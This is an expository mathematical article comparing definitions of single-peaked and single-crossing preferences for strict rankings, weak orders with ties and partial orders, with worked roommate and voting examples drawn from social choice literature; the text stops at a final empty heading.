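# Single-peaked and single-crossing preferences with ties and unacceptable partners

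## What do single-peaked and single-crossing mean when every ranking is strict and complete?

Single-peaked and single-crossing preferences are two conditions on how the members of a group rank a common set of options. Both express the idea that the group's disagreements follow a single dimension, such as left to right in politics or low to high in taxation. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be lined up so that each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction. Preferences are single-crossing when the people can be lined up so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers one is on the same side of everyone who prefers the other. Economists introduced both conditions in work on voting and taxation. Computer scientists now also study them in pairing problems, such as assigning roommates or matching organ donors with recipients.

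The classical theory mostly concerns people who rank every option and are never indifferent between two of them. Under that assumption, single-peaked preferences have several differently worded but equivalent definitions, and so do single-crossing preferences.

### Rankings, ties and refusals

An agent is whoever holds the preferences, such as a voter or a student looking for a roommate. The options may be tax rates, candidates or, in a matching problem, the other agents. A weak order ranks the options from best to worst and may include ties. Formally, it is a relation ≽, read "at least as good as", that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. Transitive means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. If both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold, the agent is indifferent, written x ~ y. If only x ≽ y holds, the agent strictly prefers x, written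 x ≻ y. A linear order is a weak order without ties. A profile is the collection of all the agents' orders.

Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable roommates with narcissistic, single-peaked, and single-crossing preferences*, work with this profile of four agents who rank one another:

| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 |
| 2 | 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 4 |
| 3 | 3 ≻ 2 ~ 4 ≻ 1 |
| 4 | 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 |

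Agents 1, 2 and 4 have linear orders. Agent 3 has a weak order with one tie, between 2 and 4. By convention, each agent is listed first in its own ranking, even though it cannot share a room with itself, because this makes later definitions shorter.

An agent's acceptable set contains the options it would take as a partner. In the table, everyone accepts everyone, so the profile is complete. Suppose agent 1 would rather live alone than with agent 4. Its acceptable set shrinks to {1, 2, 3}, its ranking becomes 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3, and the profile becomes incomplete. Bredereck and colleagues would also remove agent 1 from agent 4's list, since a pair cannot form if either agent refuses.

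### One line of options

The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948, and Kenneth Arrow arrived at them independently in 1951. Black studied group decisions over a quantity, where the condition prevents cycles in majority voting. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be odd for this politician to rank 70% second and 40% third.

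Call the left-to-right order of the options the axis, and write a ◁ b when a lies to the left of b. For linear orders there are three common ways to say that an agent is single-peaked on that axis:

- Peak condition: if x is the agent's favourite and b lies between x and a, then b ≻ a. This follows Black's original idea.
- No-valley condition: there are no three options a ◁ b ◁ c with a ≻ b and c ≻ b. Arrow's formulation was essentially this.
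- Interval condition: for every option c, the options at least as good as c form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

A profile is single-peaked if every agent's ranking is single-peaked on the same axis. The axis need not be given in advance.

Agent 2 in the table, with 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 4, satisfies all three conditions on the axis 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 3 ◁ 4. Its favourite is 2, and to the right of 2 it prefers 3 to 4. No option has better options on both sides of it. The sets of options at least as good as 2, 3, 1 and 4 are {2}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, and none has a gap.

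Elkind and colleagues prove the equivalence through a cycle of implications, the first of which is that the peak condition excludes valleys. Suppose the peak condition holds but there is a valley at b, with a to its left and c to its right, both preferred to b. The favourite x cannot be b. If x is to the left of b, then b lies between x and c, so the peak condition gives b ≻ c. If x is to the right, the same condition gives b ≻ a. Both cases contradict the assumption that a and c are preferred to b.

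Next, suppose there are no valleys but the interval condition fails for some option c. Then there are options d ◁ e ◁ f such that d and f are at least as good as c while e is worse than c. So d and f are both better than e, which makes e a valley and contradicts the assumption.

Finally, the interval condition implies the peak condition. Assume the former, and let b lie between the favourite x and some option a. The options at least as good as a include both a and x, so they must also include b. Hence b ≽ a, and because the ranking has no ties, b ≻ a.

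The last step requires strict rankings. If ties were possible, the argument would show only that b ≽ a, and an agent might be indifferent between a and b where the peak condition requires b ≻ a. The phrase "the agent's favourite" also assumes that there is only one. The step from "no valleys" to "intervals" does not depend on the absence of ties.

Strictness also lets us rule out valleys in a linear order by checking only triples of immediate neighbours on the axis, which for ten options means 8 triples instead of 120. Take a wide valley a ◁ b ◁ c and some a′ between a and b. If a′ ≻ b, then a′, b and c form a narrower valley. If b ≻ a′, then a, a′ and b do. Repeating this step eventually gives a valley of three immediate neighbours. But if a′ ~ b, neither case applies, so checking only neighbours can miss a valley whose lowest options are tied.

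The same issue arises in older definitions. Grofman's *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* defines a single-peaked curve as one whose slope changes sign at most once, from up to down. This is clear for a strict ranking, because the curve is always rising or falling. But if the curve has a level stretch at the top or partway down, whether it is single-peaked depends on how one reads "changes sign".

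In a single-peaked linear order, only the two ends of the axis can come last, since any other option in last place would be a valley. So if three different options each come last for some agent, the profile is not single-peaked on any axis. The same reasoning gives the number of single-peaked rankings on a fixed axis. If we fill a ranking from the bottom up, each place can go to either end of the remaining axis, until one option is left for the top. With m options, this gives 2^(m−1) rankings. For ten options, that is 512 out of more than 3.6 million linear orders.

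### One line of agents

Single-crossing uses an order of the agents and needs no given order of the options. A profile of linear orders is single-crossing if we can arrange the agents in a row so that, for each pair of options a and b, the preference between a and b switches at most once along the row. The switch can occur at different places for different pairs, but the row must be the same for all pairs.

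*Map of Elections* (2024) has a small example with four voters and four candidates:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| v₁ | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d |
| v₂ | a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c |
| v₃ | d ≻ a ≻ c ≻ b |
| v₄ | d ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a |

Only the pair {c, d} switches between v₁ and v₂. The pairs {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d} switch between v₂ and v₃, and the pairs {a, b} and {a, c} switch between v₃ and v₄. Each of the six pairs therefore switches exactly once.

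The idea of single-crossing goes back to the economics of income tax. Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, asks what tax schedule maximises welfare when people have the same tastes but different skills. A person of skill n who works for a time y delivers ny units of labour. Mirrlees assumes that, at a given level of consumption, the more a person already works, the more extra consumption they need in return for working one per cent more. A more skilled person delivers the same labour in less time, and so needs less extra consumption to deliver one per cent more. On a plot of consumption against labour delivered, the more skilled person's indifference curve through any point is therefore flatter than the less skilled person's, so the two people's curves can cross only once. As a result, the more skilled deliver at least as much labour as the less skilled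 under any tax schedule.

Thomas Romer in 1975 and Kevin Roberts in 1977 added voting to this model, as Berliant and Boyer (2022) recount in *Politics and Income Taxes*. Romer and Roberts considered taxes with a constant marginal rate, where the revenue is returned to everyone as an equal lump sum and people adjust how much they work. Preferences over such taxes are not single-peaked in general, but they are single-crossing, because everyone receives the same lump sum while a higher rate costs the rich more. As Saporiti (2009) explains in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, if a moderately rich person prefers the higher of two rates, then a poorer person, who gains more from redistribution, must prefer it too.

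Later authors often credit Mirrlees and Roberts together. According to *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* (2018), both observed that voters on income tax may be ordered so that, for any two tax rates, the preference between them switches at most once along the order. That describes Roberts's setting better than Mirrlees's. The Spence–Mirrlees condition, which orders the slopes of indifference curves, links the two. Saporiti notes that this condition is equivalent to single-crossing under differentiability and some mild further assumptions.

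*Single-crossing Implementation* (2019) gives the example of voters ranking flat tax rates of 25%, 28%, 33% and 45%. If each voter weighs the tax bill against the public services it would pay for, ordering the voters by income should make the profile single-crossing. But a single voter in the middle of that order can break the pattern by misjudging what a rate would mean and swapping two rates in their ranking.

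Single-crossing also has several formulations that are equivalent for linear orders. *Map of Elections* requires the agents who prefer a to b to stand together at the beginning or end of the row. Elkind and colleagues require those who prefer a and those who prefer b each to occupy an unbroken stretch. A third formulation, close to Saporiti's explanation, requires that whenever two agents agree on a pair, everyone standing between them agrees as well. An agent who is indifferent between a and b belongs to neither group, so the formulations can differ on where that agent may stand.

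The row of agents is much less flexible than the axis of options. A single ranking of m options is single-peaked on 2^(m−1) different axes, whereas a single-crossing profile whose rankings all differ has only one valid row, up to reversal. The first agent in that row must disagree with the second about some pair of options. Since the order of that pair cannot switch back later in the row, the first agent disagrees with everyone else about it and must therefore stand at one end of any valid row. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining agents.

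A single-crossing profile over m options contains at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 different rankings. Between neighbours with different rankings, at least one pair of options switches order, and each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs can switch only once. For ten options the limit is 46, whereas 512 different rankings can be single-peaked on one axis.

### Neither condition implies the other

Single-peakedness requires a suitable ordering of the options along a line, while single-crossing requires one of the agents. Neither property implies the other, as Bredereck and colleagues show with two profiles of four agents, all with complete linear orders.

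| Agent | Single-peaked only | Single-crossing only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 |
| 2 | 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 |
| 3 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 | 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 |
| 4 | 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 | 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 |

The profile in the middle column is single-peaked on the axis 3 ◁ 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 4. Everyone's favourite is one of the two options in the centre, and the ranking falls from there on both sides. But no row of agents makes the profile single-crossing. Agents 1 and 3 disagree with agents 2 and 4 about options 1 and 2, so one of those pairs must take the first two places in the row. Agents 1 and 2 disagree with agents 3 and 4 about options 3 and 4, so the first two places must also go to one of these pairs, which is impossible because no pair meets both requirements.

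The preferences in the right-hand column are single-crossing but not single-peaked. There are only two different rankings, and with the agents in numerical order, the ranking changes only once, in the middle. One agent ranks option 4 last and another ranks option 2 last, so these options must be the two ends of any single-peaked axis. Up to reversal, that leaves 2 ◁ 1 ◁ 3 ◁ 4 and 2 ◁ 3 ◁ 1 ◁ 4. On the first, agent 3 has a valley at option 3, which it ranks below both 1 and 4. On the second, agent 1 has a valley at option 3, which it ranks below both 2 and 1.

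A profile can have either property without the other. The four voters from *Map of Elections* are single-crossing but not single-peaked, because each of the four candidates comes last once and single-peaked rankings allow at most two different candidates in last place. Saporiti gives an example of the reverse with three agents. The rankings x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w, z ≻ y ≻ x ≻ w and y ≻ x ≻ w ≻ z are single-peaked on w ◁ x ◁ y ◁ z. But the first agent disagrees with the other two about {x, y}, the second about {x, z} and the third about {z, w}. They are not single-crossing, because all three agents would have to be at an end of the order.

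### Roommates, stability and narcissism

In the stable roommates problem, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1960s, an even number of agents have preferences over one another as partners. A matching is a set of pairs in which nobody appears twice. Two agents who accept each other but are not partners form a blocking pair if each of them either has no partner or strictly prefers the other to their present partner. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair. Writers on the subject call this weak stability to distinguish it from strong and super stability, which are more demanding but equivalent to it when there are no ties.

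The four-agent profile at the start has two stable matchings. One pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Agent 2 would prefer to live with 3, but 3 is indifferent between 2 and 4 and would gain nothing by switching. The other pairs 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Agent 4 would prefer to live with 3, but 3 would again gain nothing by switching.

Stable matchings need not exist, even when every ranking is strict and complete. Suppose agent 3's ranking changes to 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 4. Apart from themselves, agent 1 now most wants 2, agent 2 most wants 3, agent 3 most wants 1, and all three put agent 4 last. Whoever is matched with 4 and the agent who most wants that partner would both rather be with each other than with their current partners. This profile is not single-peaked because each of 1, 2 and 3 is ranked last among the three by some agent.

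Bredereck and colleagues use room temperature to motivate studying structured preferences. Each agent has an ideal temperature and prefers partners whose ideal is close to its own. If four agents have ideals of 17, 19, 20 and 24 degrees, the agent at 19 ranks the others 20, 17, 24, and the agent at 24 ranks them 20, 19, 17. These preferences are single-peaked when the agents are ordered by ideal temperature. They are also single-crossing, because for any two possible partners, everyone whose ideal is below the midpoint of the partners' ideals prefers the cooler partner, and everyone above it prefers the warmer one.

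The preferences are also narcissistic, which means that every agent strictly prefers itself to every other acceptable agent. For example, the agent whose ideal is 19 degrees ranks itself first because no other agent's ideal is closer to 19. Narcissism alone does not guarantee a stable matching, as the profile with the changed agent 3 shows. But John Bartholdi and Michael Trick proved that if the preferences are complete linear orders that are both narcissistic and single-peaked, there is exactly one stable matching.

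When preferences are narcissistic, single-crossing implies single-peakedness, although the converse still fails. Alejandro Saporiti and Fernando Tohmé proved this implication for complete linear orders, with the row of agents as the axis. Suppose agent i ranked k below both j and l, where j comes before k and l comes after k in the row. On the pair {j, k}, agents j and k each prefer themselves, and i agrees with j, so i must stand before k. On the pair {k, l}, agents k and l each prefer themselves, and i agrees with l, so i must also stand after k, which is a contradiction.

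### Easy and hard problems

Much of the interest in these conditions is computational. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For strict preferences, Robert Irving found an algorithm for the roommates problem that takes on the order of n² steps for 2n agents, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the work. Trying every way of pairing the agents takes work that grows much faster, since there are 945 ways to pair up 10 agents, about 655 million for 20, and about 3 × 10²³ for 40.

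The other term, NP-complete, applies to yes-or-no questions. A question is in the class NP if every yes answer has evidence that one can check in polynomial time. "Does this profile have a stable matching?" is in NP. Checking a matching of 40 agents requires examining only 780 pairs to see whether any of them blocks it, however long it took to find the matching. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every question in NP. Computer scientists therefore treat a proof of NP-completeness as strong evidence that no algorithm is fast on all inputs. Some cases can still be easy, and restricting the inputs, for instance to single-peaked profiles, may make the whole question easy.

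Allowing ties makes the roommates problem NP-complete, even when preferences are complete. Ties also arise naturally. An agent whose ideal temperature is 20 degrees has no reason to prefer a roommate whose ideal is 18 to one whose ideal is 22. If those are the two best partners available, the agent has no single favourite, so its preferences violate the peak condition as stated, even though they contain no valley. The agent may also refuse to live with anyone whose ideal is more than five degrees from its own, which leaves part of the axis out of its ranking. Definitions that agree for strict and complete rankings can therefore disagree when agents may be indifferent between options or refuse some of them, so we have to choose which definition to keep.

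## What does single-peaked mean when an agent is indifferent between options?

Extensions of single-peakedness to weak orders differ in how much of the peak condition they keep. Much of the caution about choosing between them comes from voting theory. In *Top Monotonicity*, Barberà and Moreno (2008) call loosening the definition to allow for indifference "a delicate matter", because it can destroy the regularities of majority rule. In *Arrow on domain conditions*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019) say that several options can safely tie for best, and an option on one side of the peak can safely tie with one on the other, but other ties can undo the results that single-peakedness guarantees. In *Indifferences and Domain Restrictions*, Barberà (2007) gives examples in which ties only make a result harder to state, and others in which they help.

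### From one best option to many ties

Four definitions appear in the literature. All of them require one axis that suits every agent, so they differ only in what they require of a single ranking once the axis is fixed:

- Black's definition: the agent has exactly one best option, and preference falls strictly with each step away from it on either side.
- Arrow's definition: the same, except that two neighbouring options may tie for best.
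- Single-plateaued: any number of neighbouring options may tie for best, and preference falls strictly with each step away from this plateau on either side.
- Possibly single-peaked: there is some way of breaking the agent's ties that produces a single-peaked linear order.

Every ranking that meets one of these definitions also meets the ones below it in the list.

Black's definition keeps the peak condition unchanged. The agent strictly prefers the nearer of two options on the same side of the peak, so it can be indifferent only between options on opposite sides. At most two options can therefore tie with each other, since two of any three would lie on the same side.

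Arrow's 1951 definition differs slightly from Black's, as Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson pointed out ten years later. An agent that judges options purely by their distance from its ideal always satisfies Arrow's definition, but it satisfies Black's only if a single option is closest. If the ideal lies halfway between two neighbouring options, both are best, so the agent doesn't satisfy Black's definition.

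Black added single-plateaued preferences in a 1958 book. They fit an agent who is equally happy with anything in a certain range and likes options less as they get further from it in either direction.

Martin Lackner introduced possibly single-peaked preferences in 2014. Fitzsimmons (2014), in *Single-Peaked Consistency for Weak Orders Is Easy*, calls them existentially single-peaked and restates the definition without mentioning tie-breaking. In this version, preference rises or stays level from left to right along the axis until it reaches the best options, then falls or stays level. Level stretches can occur anywhere, not only at the top. Some economists call such preferences weakly single-peaked.

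### Five rankings on one axis

Suppose five possible roommates, a, b, c, d and e, have ideal temperatures of 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 degrees, so the axis is a ◁ b ◁ c ◁ d ◁ e. Five agents are choosing among them. Agents 1 and 2 have ideals of 20 and 19 degrees and judge roommates only by distance from their own ideal. Agent 3 also has an ideal of 20 but is equally happy with anyone within three degrees of it. Agent 4 has an ideal of 24 and sorts roommates into three groups: those at most one degree away, those at most four degrees away, and the rest. Agent 5 prefers both b and d to c, whose ideal lies between theirs.

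| Agent | Ranking | Black | Arrow | Single-plateaued | Possibly single-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c ≻ b ~ d ≻ a ~ e | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | b ~ c ≻ a ~ d ≻ e | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | b ~ c ~ d ≻ a ~ e | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | e ≻ c ~ d ≻ a ~ b | no | no | no | yes |
| 5 | b ~ d ≻ c ≻ a ~ e | no | no | no | no |

Agent 2 has two best options, but Black's definition allows only one. Agent 3 has three, which exceeds Arrow's limit of two. Agent 4 has a single favourite, but c and d tie on the same side of it, as do a and b. Fitzsimmons uses this ranking, with different letters, to show that a possibly single-peaked ranking need not be single-plateaued. Agent 5 has two best options, like agent 2, but they are not neighbours. Both are strictly better than c, so breaking ties cannot remove the valley at c.

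One procedure generates all the rankings that satisfy any of these definitions. It starts with the best options, which must form a stretch of the axis, then adds the next-best group at the ends of the stretch, and continues until the stretch covers the whole axis. In a possibly single-peaked ranking, the starting stretch can have any length, and each later group can add any number of options at either end or both. In a single-plateaued ranking, each later group adds at most one option at each end. Arrow's definition also limits the starting stretch to at most two options, and Black's limits it to one.

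The definitions differ widely in how many rankings they allow. Five options have 541 weak orders. On a given axis, 116 of them are possibly single-peaked, 49 are single-plateaued, 41 satisfy Arrow's definition, and 29 satisfy Black's, of which only 16 have no ties.

The increase from 49 to 116 comes entirely from ties below the top. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2016) observe in *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* that possibly single-peaked and single-plateaued preferences coincide if agents have ties only among their best options.

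Ties below the top can also decide whether a whole profile has an axis. Suppose that there are three options and each of three agents merely names a favourite:

- a ≻ b ~ c
- b ≻ a ~ c
- c ≻ a ~ b

On any axis, an agent's best option forms a stretch by itself, and all three options together form one too. The profile is therefore possibly single-peaked on every axis. It is not single-plateaued on any axis, because an agent whose favourite is at an end has two tied options on the same side of it, which single-plateaued preferences don't allow. Each of a, b and c would have to be in the middle, and only one can be.

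### One name for several conditions

Definitions of single-plateaued preferences vary. Elkind and colleagues allow ties only among the best options, and note that other authors also allow ties between options on opposite sides of the plateau. The table follows the looser definition, which Barberà and Moreno use, as does Fitzsimmons. Under the stricter one, agents 1, 2 and 3 would all fail because they have ties below their best options. Black's definition would then no longer be a special case of single-plateaued preferences, since agent 1 satisfies Black's definition but would not be single-plateaued.

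Peter Fishburn's 1973 book on social choice uses "single-peaked" for what Black called single-plateaued. A theorem about "single-peaked weak orders" may therefore concern any of several conditions, depending on how many options the author allows to tie, and where.

For the roommates problem, the differences near the top disappear if preferences are narcissistic, because each agent's only best option is then itself. With only one best option, any ranking that is single-plateaued or satisfies Arrow's definition also satisfies Black's. Black's definition and possibly single-peaked preferences then differ only in whether an agent may be indifferent between two others on the same side of itself.

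### Three forms of the widest definition

For weak orders on a fixed axis, the no-valley and interval conditions are still equivalent, and each holds exactly when the order is possibly single-peaked.

Breaking ties does not change any strict preference, so if b is a valley between a and c, it stays below both however ties are broken. Breaking ties therefore cannot make a ranking with a valley single-peaked.

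If there are no valleys, the interval condition holds by the same argument as for strict rankings. For the converse, suppose there is a valley at b, with a on one side and c on the other. The options at least as good as the less preferred of a and c (or as either one, if they tie) include both a and c but not b, so they do not form an unbroken stretch.

In *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019) construct a single-peaked linear order from a weak order without valleys by filling the linear order from the bottom up. At each step, at least one of the leftmost and rightmost remaining options on the axis must be among the worst that remain, possibly tied with others. Otherwise some worst option would lie between them and be strictly worse than both, forming a valley. They put such an outermost option in the lowest free place, remove it from the axis,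 and repeat.

The resulting linear order respects all of the agent's strict preferences, because each step takes one of the worst remaining options, so every option above it is at least as good. The order is also single-peaked, because b could form a valley only if the procedure took it while options remained on both sides, and the procedure always takes an outermost remaining option.

Take agent 3, with b ~ c ~ d ≻ a ~ e, as an example. Fitzsimmons and Lackner take the rightmost option whenever it qualifies. Here e is tied for worst, so it goes last. The next rightmost option, d, is better than a, so a goes second to last. The other three are tied, so the procedure takes d, then c, then b. The result is b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ e, which is single-peaked. Breaking the same ties differently can give b ≻ d ≻ c ≻ a ≻ e, which has a valley at c.

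Since the procedure deals with one agent at a time, the equivalence also holds for a whole profile on a common axis. Finding a suitable axis is a separate problem.

### When every way of breaking ties must work

Under a stricter definition, a profile is necessarily single-peaked on an axis if every way of breaking the ties gives single-peaked linear orders. Fitzsimmons and Lackner prove that for weak orders this is the same as Arrow's definition.

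To see why, suppose three options tie at any level of the ranking. One of them lies between the other two on the axis, and breaking the ties so that it comes last of the three creates a valley. Two tied options on the same side of a better one can also create a valley. If p ◁ a ◁ b and p ≻ a ~ b, then ranking b above a makes a valley at a. A necessarily single-peaked ranking can therefore have at most two best options, and preference must fall strictly on each side of them. Two best options must be neighbours, since any option between them would be a valley.

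Conversely, suppose a ranking satisfies Arrow's definition but some way of breaking its ties creates a valley at b, with a and c on either side. Then a and c are both at least as good as b in the original ranking. If b is not one of the best options, then either a or c lies on the far side of b from the best options and is therefore strictly worse than b, a contradiction. If b is one of the best options, then a and c must be tied with it for best, which is also a contradiction because Arrow's definition allows at most two best options.

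This requirement is very restrictive. If a voter ranks three favourites out of ten candidates and leaves the other seven tied, there is no axis on which the ranking is necessarily single-peaked. It is possibly single-peaked on any axis where the three favourites stand together and the third is not between the other two. An agent who is indifferent between all the options does not conflict with any axis in an ordinary sense, but with three or more options, there is no axis on which this agent's ranking is necessarily single-peaked either.

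### Indifference and missing information

A tie in someone's recorded preferences can mean that the person considers two options equally good, or that nobody has found out which one they prefer. Fitzsimmons and Lackner repeat a distinction between two sources of missing information: a voter may be unable or unwilling to give a full ranking, or may be able to give one that is not available when the decision has to be made.

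If ties stand for missing information, we usually assume that each agent has a true linear order, of which we know only a part. "Possibly single-peaked" then means that the true orders could be single-peaked, and "necessarily single-peaked" means that they must be. Applying Black's definition directly to the recorded ranking makes little sense here, because missing answers would count as evidence against single-peakedness. Suppose that agent 4's ranking, e ≻ c ~ d ≻ a ~ b, comes from a questionnaire that did not ask it to compare c with d or a with b. The agent's true order may be e ≻ d ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a, which is single-peaked by every definition.

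If the ties express indifference, there is no true linear order behind them, and breaking them is only a mathematical device. The interval condition gives a more natural reason for counting agent 4 as single-peaked. Whatever standard agent 4 sets, the roommates who meet it form an unbroken stretch of the temperature scale. Black's definition, Arrow's and the single-plateaued condition also require each further step away from the agent's best options to be strictly worse for it. That is plausible for someone who measures distances exactly, but less so for someone who thinks in broad categories.

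Fitzsimmons and Lackner point out that the same algorithms apply whether ties represent indifference or missing comparisons, since the task of finding an axis is the same. They do not consider the case where one agent's ranking contains both kinds of tie.

### Missing comparisons and a second kind of valley

Indifference in a weak order is transitive, so if a ~ b and b ~ c, then a ~ c. Missing comparisons need not follow this rule. Suppose we know only that an agent prefers a to b. If we treated the missing comparisons of a with c and c with b as ties, transitivity would imply that a and b are tied, which contradicts the known preference. Such incomplete information forms a partial order, in which strict preferences are transitive and never hold in both directions, but any pair of options may lack a comparison. A partial order is possibly single-peaked on an axis if we can fill in the missing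 comparisons to get a linear order that is single-peaked on that axis.

For partial orders, ruling out valleys is no longer enough. Let a, b, c and d have ideal temperatures of 16, 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and suppose an agent reports only that a ≻ b and d ≻ c. No option is worse than two others, so there is no valley. Someone who likes a cold room could hold the first preference, and someone who likes a warm room could hold the second. But no single-peaked order on the axis a ◁ b ◁ c ◁ d contains both, because such an order must rank one of the two ends, a or d, last, and here a is above b and d is above c.

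Fitzsimmons and Lackner call this pattern a u-valley and the ordinary kind a v-valley. A u-valley consists of four different options a, b, c and d, where b and c lie between a and d on the axis, in either order, and a ≻ b and d ≻ c.

Every weak order that contains a u-valley also contains a v-valley, because b and c are always comparable. If c is at least as good as b, then d ≻ c implies d ≻ b, so b is strictly worse than both a and d. If b is at least as good as c, then a ≻ b implies a ≻ c, so c is strictly worse than both. For example, if a ~ d ≻ b ~ c, then b and c are both v-valleys, but checking only immediate neighbours would miss them.

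For a partial order on a given axis, ruling out both kinds of valley is enough. The construction from the bottom up still works, provided that at every step one of the two outermost remaining options is not preferred to any other remaining option. Suppose this fails, so that the leftmost option a is preferred to some b, and the rightmost option d is preferred to some c. There are three cases:

- If b and c are different options between a and d, the four options form a u-valley.
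- If b and c are the same option, it lies between a and d and is a v-valley.
- If b is d itself, then a ≻ d ≻ c, so c is worse than both ends and is a v-valley. If c is a itself, b is a v-valley for the same reason.

Each case contradicts the assumption that the partial order contains neither kind of valley, so the construction can always continue.

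## What does single-crossing mean when an agent is indifferent between options?

Single-crossing allows the preference between any two options to switch at most once along the row of agents. If some agents are indifferent between two options, a definition must also settle where in the row they may stand. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015), in *The Complexity of Recognizing Incomplete Single-Crossing Preferences*, compare three conditions:

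- Tie-sensitive single-crossing: for every pair of options a and b, the agents who prefer a stand at one end of the row, those who prefer b stand at the other end, and those who are indifferent stand in between.
- Seemingly single-crossing: for every pair, the agents who prefer a all stand on one side of those who prefer b. Indifferent agents may stand anywhere.
- Possibly single-crossing: there is some way of breaking all the ties that produces a single-crossing profile of linear orders.

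In each case, the same row must work for every pair. The name "tie-sensitive" comes from Bredereck and colleagues, while Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues call the same condition "weakly single-crossing".

For a single pair of options, the first two conditions differ as follows:

| Views on a and b along the row | Tie-sensitive | Seemingly |
|---|---|---|
| a, tie, b | yes | yes |
| a, a, tie | yes | yes |
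| tie, a, b | no | yes |
| a, tie, a | no | yes |
| a, b, a | no | no |

Nobody prefers b in the second or fourth line. The tie-sensitive condition allows the second, where the indifferent agent stands at the end, but not the fourth, where the indifferent agent stands between two agents who prefer a. It therefore restricts the order of the row even for pairs about which nobody disagrees.

Both kinds of row can arise from room temperatures. Suppose two roommates have ideals of 22 and 24 degrees, and four agents with ideals of 16, 21, 24 and 30 degrees stand in that order. If the agents judge roommates only by distance, the first two prefer the roommate at 22 and the last two prefer the one at 24. An agent with an ideal of exactly 23 would be indifferent and would stand between these two groups, as the tie-sensitive condition requires. But suppose agents are indifferent between any two roommates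 whose ideals are both more than five degrees from their own. Then the agents at 16 and 30 are indifferent, and the row becomes tie, 22, 24, tie, which is seemingly single-crossing but not tie-sensitive.

### Breaking every tie by the same list

Every tie-sensitive profile is possibly single-crossing. Bredereck and colleagues prove this by listing the options in an arbitrary fixed order, such as alphabetical order, and breaking every agent's ties in favour of the option that comes first.

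Each agent's new ranking is still transitive. Suppose instead that it puts x above y, y above z, and z above x. Breaking ties does not reverse any strict preference, so the agent's original ranking had x ≽ y, y ≽ z and z ≽ x. By transitivity, all three options were tied, so the new ranking follows their order in the list. The list would then have x before y, y before z and z before x, which is impossible.

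We also need to check that no pair switches twice. If x comes before y on the list, the pair's row in the original profile reads x, …, x, tie, …, tie, y, …, y, or the reverse. The list turns every tie into a preference for x, so the middle group joins the agents who already preferred x, and the same row still has at most one switch.

All the agents must use the same list. If the row is x, tie, tie, y and the two indifferent agents break their ties separately, the row could become x, y, x, y, which has three switches.

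The proof works for any list, and this property characterises the tie-sensitive condition. For a given row, it is enough to break the ties once in alphabetical order and once in reverse. If both profiles are single-crossing on that row, the original profile satisfies the tie-sensitive condition on it. To see why, take any pair x and y. One list breaks every tie between them in favour of x, so the agents who strictly prefer y must form an unbroken group at one end of the row. The other list breaks these ties in favour of y, so the agents who strictly prefer x must also form an unbroken group at an end. If both groups have members, they are at opposite ends, with the indifferent agents between them. If only one does, the indifferent agents fill the rest of the row.

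### Possibly single-crossing but not tie-sensitive

The converse fails. The profile from the last section in which three agents each merely name a favourite also separates these two conditions:

- Agent 1: a ≻ b ~ c
- Agent 2: b ≻ a ~ c
- Agent 3: c ≻ a ~ b

Agents 1 and 2 disagree about a and b, and agent 3 is indifferent, so the tie-sensitive condition requires agent 3 to be in the middle. Similarly, {a, c} requires agent 2 to be in the middle, and {b, c} requires agent 1. No row can satisfy all three requirements. But we can break the ties to get a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ a ≻ c and c ≻ b ≻ a, which are single-crossing with the agents in numerical order. Since the profile is symmetric in the three agents and their favourites, every other row also works if we break the ties suitably.

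A single tie can be enough to separate the conditions, as this profile from Bredereck and colleagues shows:

| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ~ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 |
| 2 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 |
| 3 | 4 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 |
| 4 | 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 |

Agent 1 is the only one who prefers option 3 to option 4, so it must stand at one end. Agent 4 is the only one who prefers option 3 to option 2, so it must stand at the other end. Agents 1 and 2 prefer option 1 to option 3, while agents 3 and 4 prefer option 3, so agent 2 must stand next to agent 1. The only possible order, up to reversal, is agents 1, 2, 3, 4. Agent 1 is indifferent between options 1 and 2, agent 2 prefers option 1, and agents 3 and 4 prefer option 2. The indifferent agent is at the end instead of between those who prefer option 1 and those who prefer option 2, so the profile is not tie-sensitive. But if agent 1 breaks its tie in favour of option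 1, the profile becomes single-crossing.

### Copying the nearest opinion

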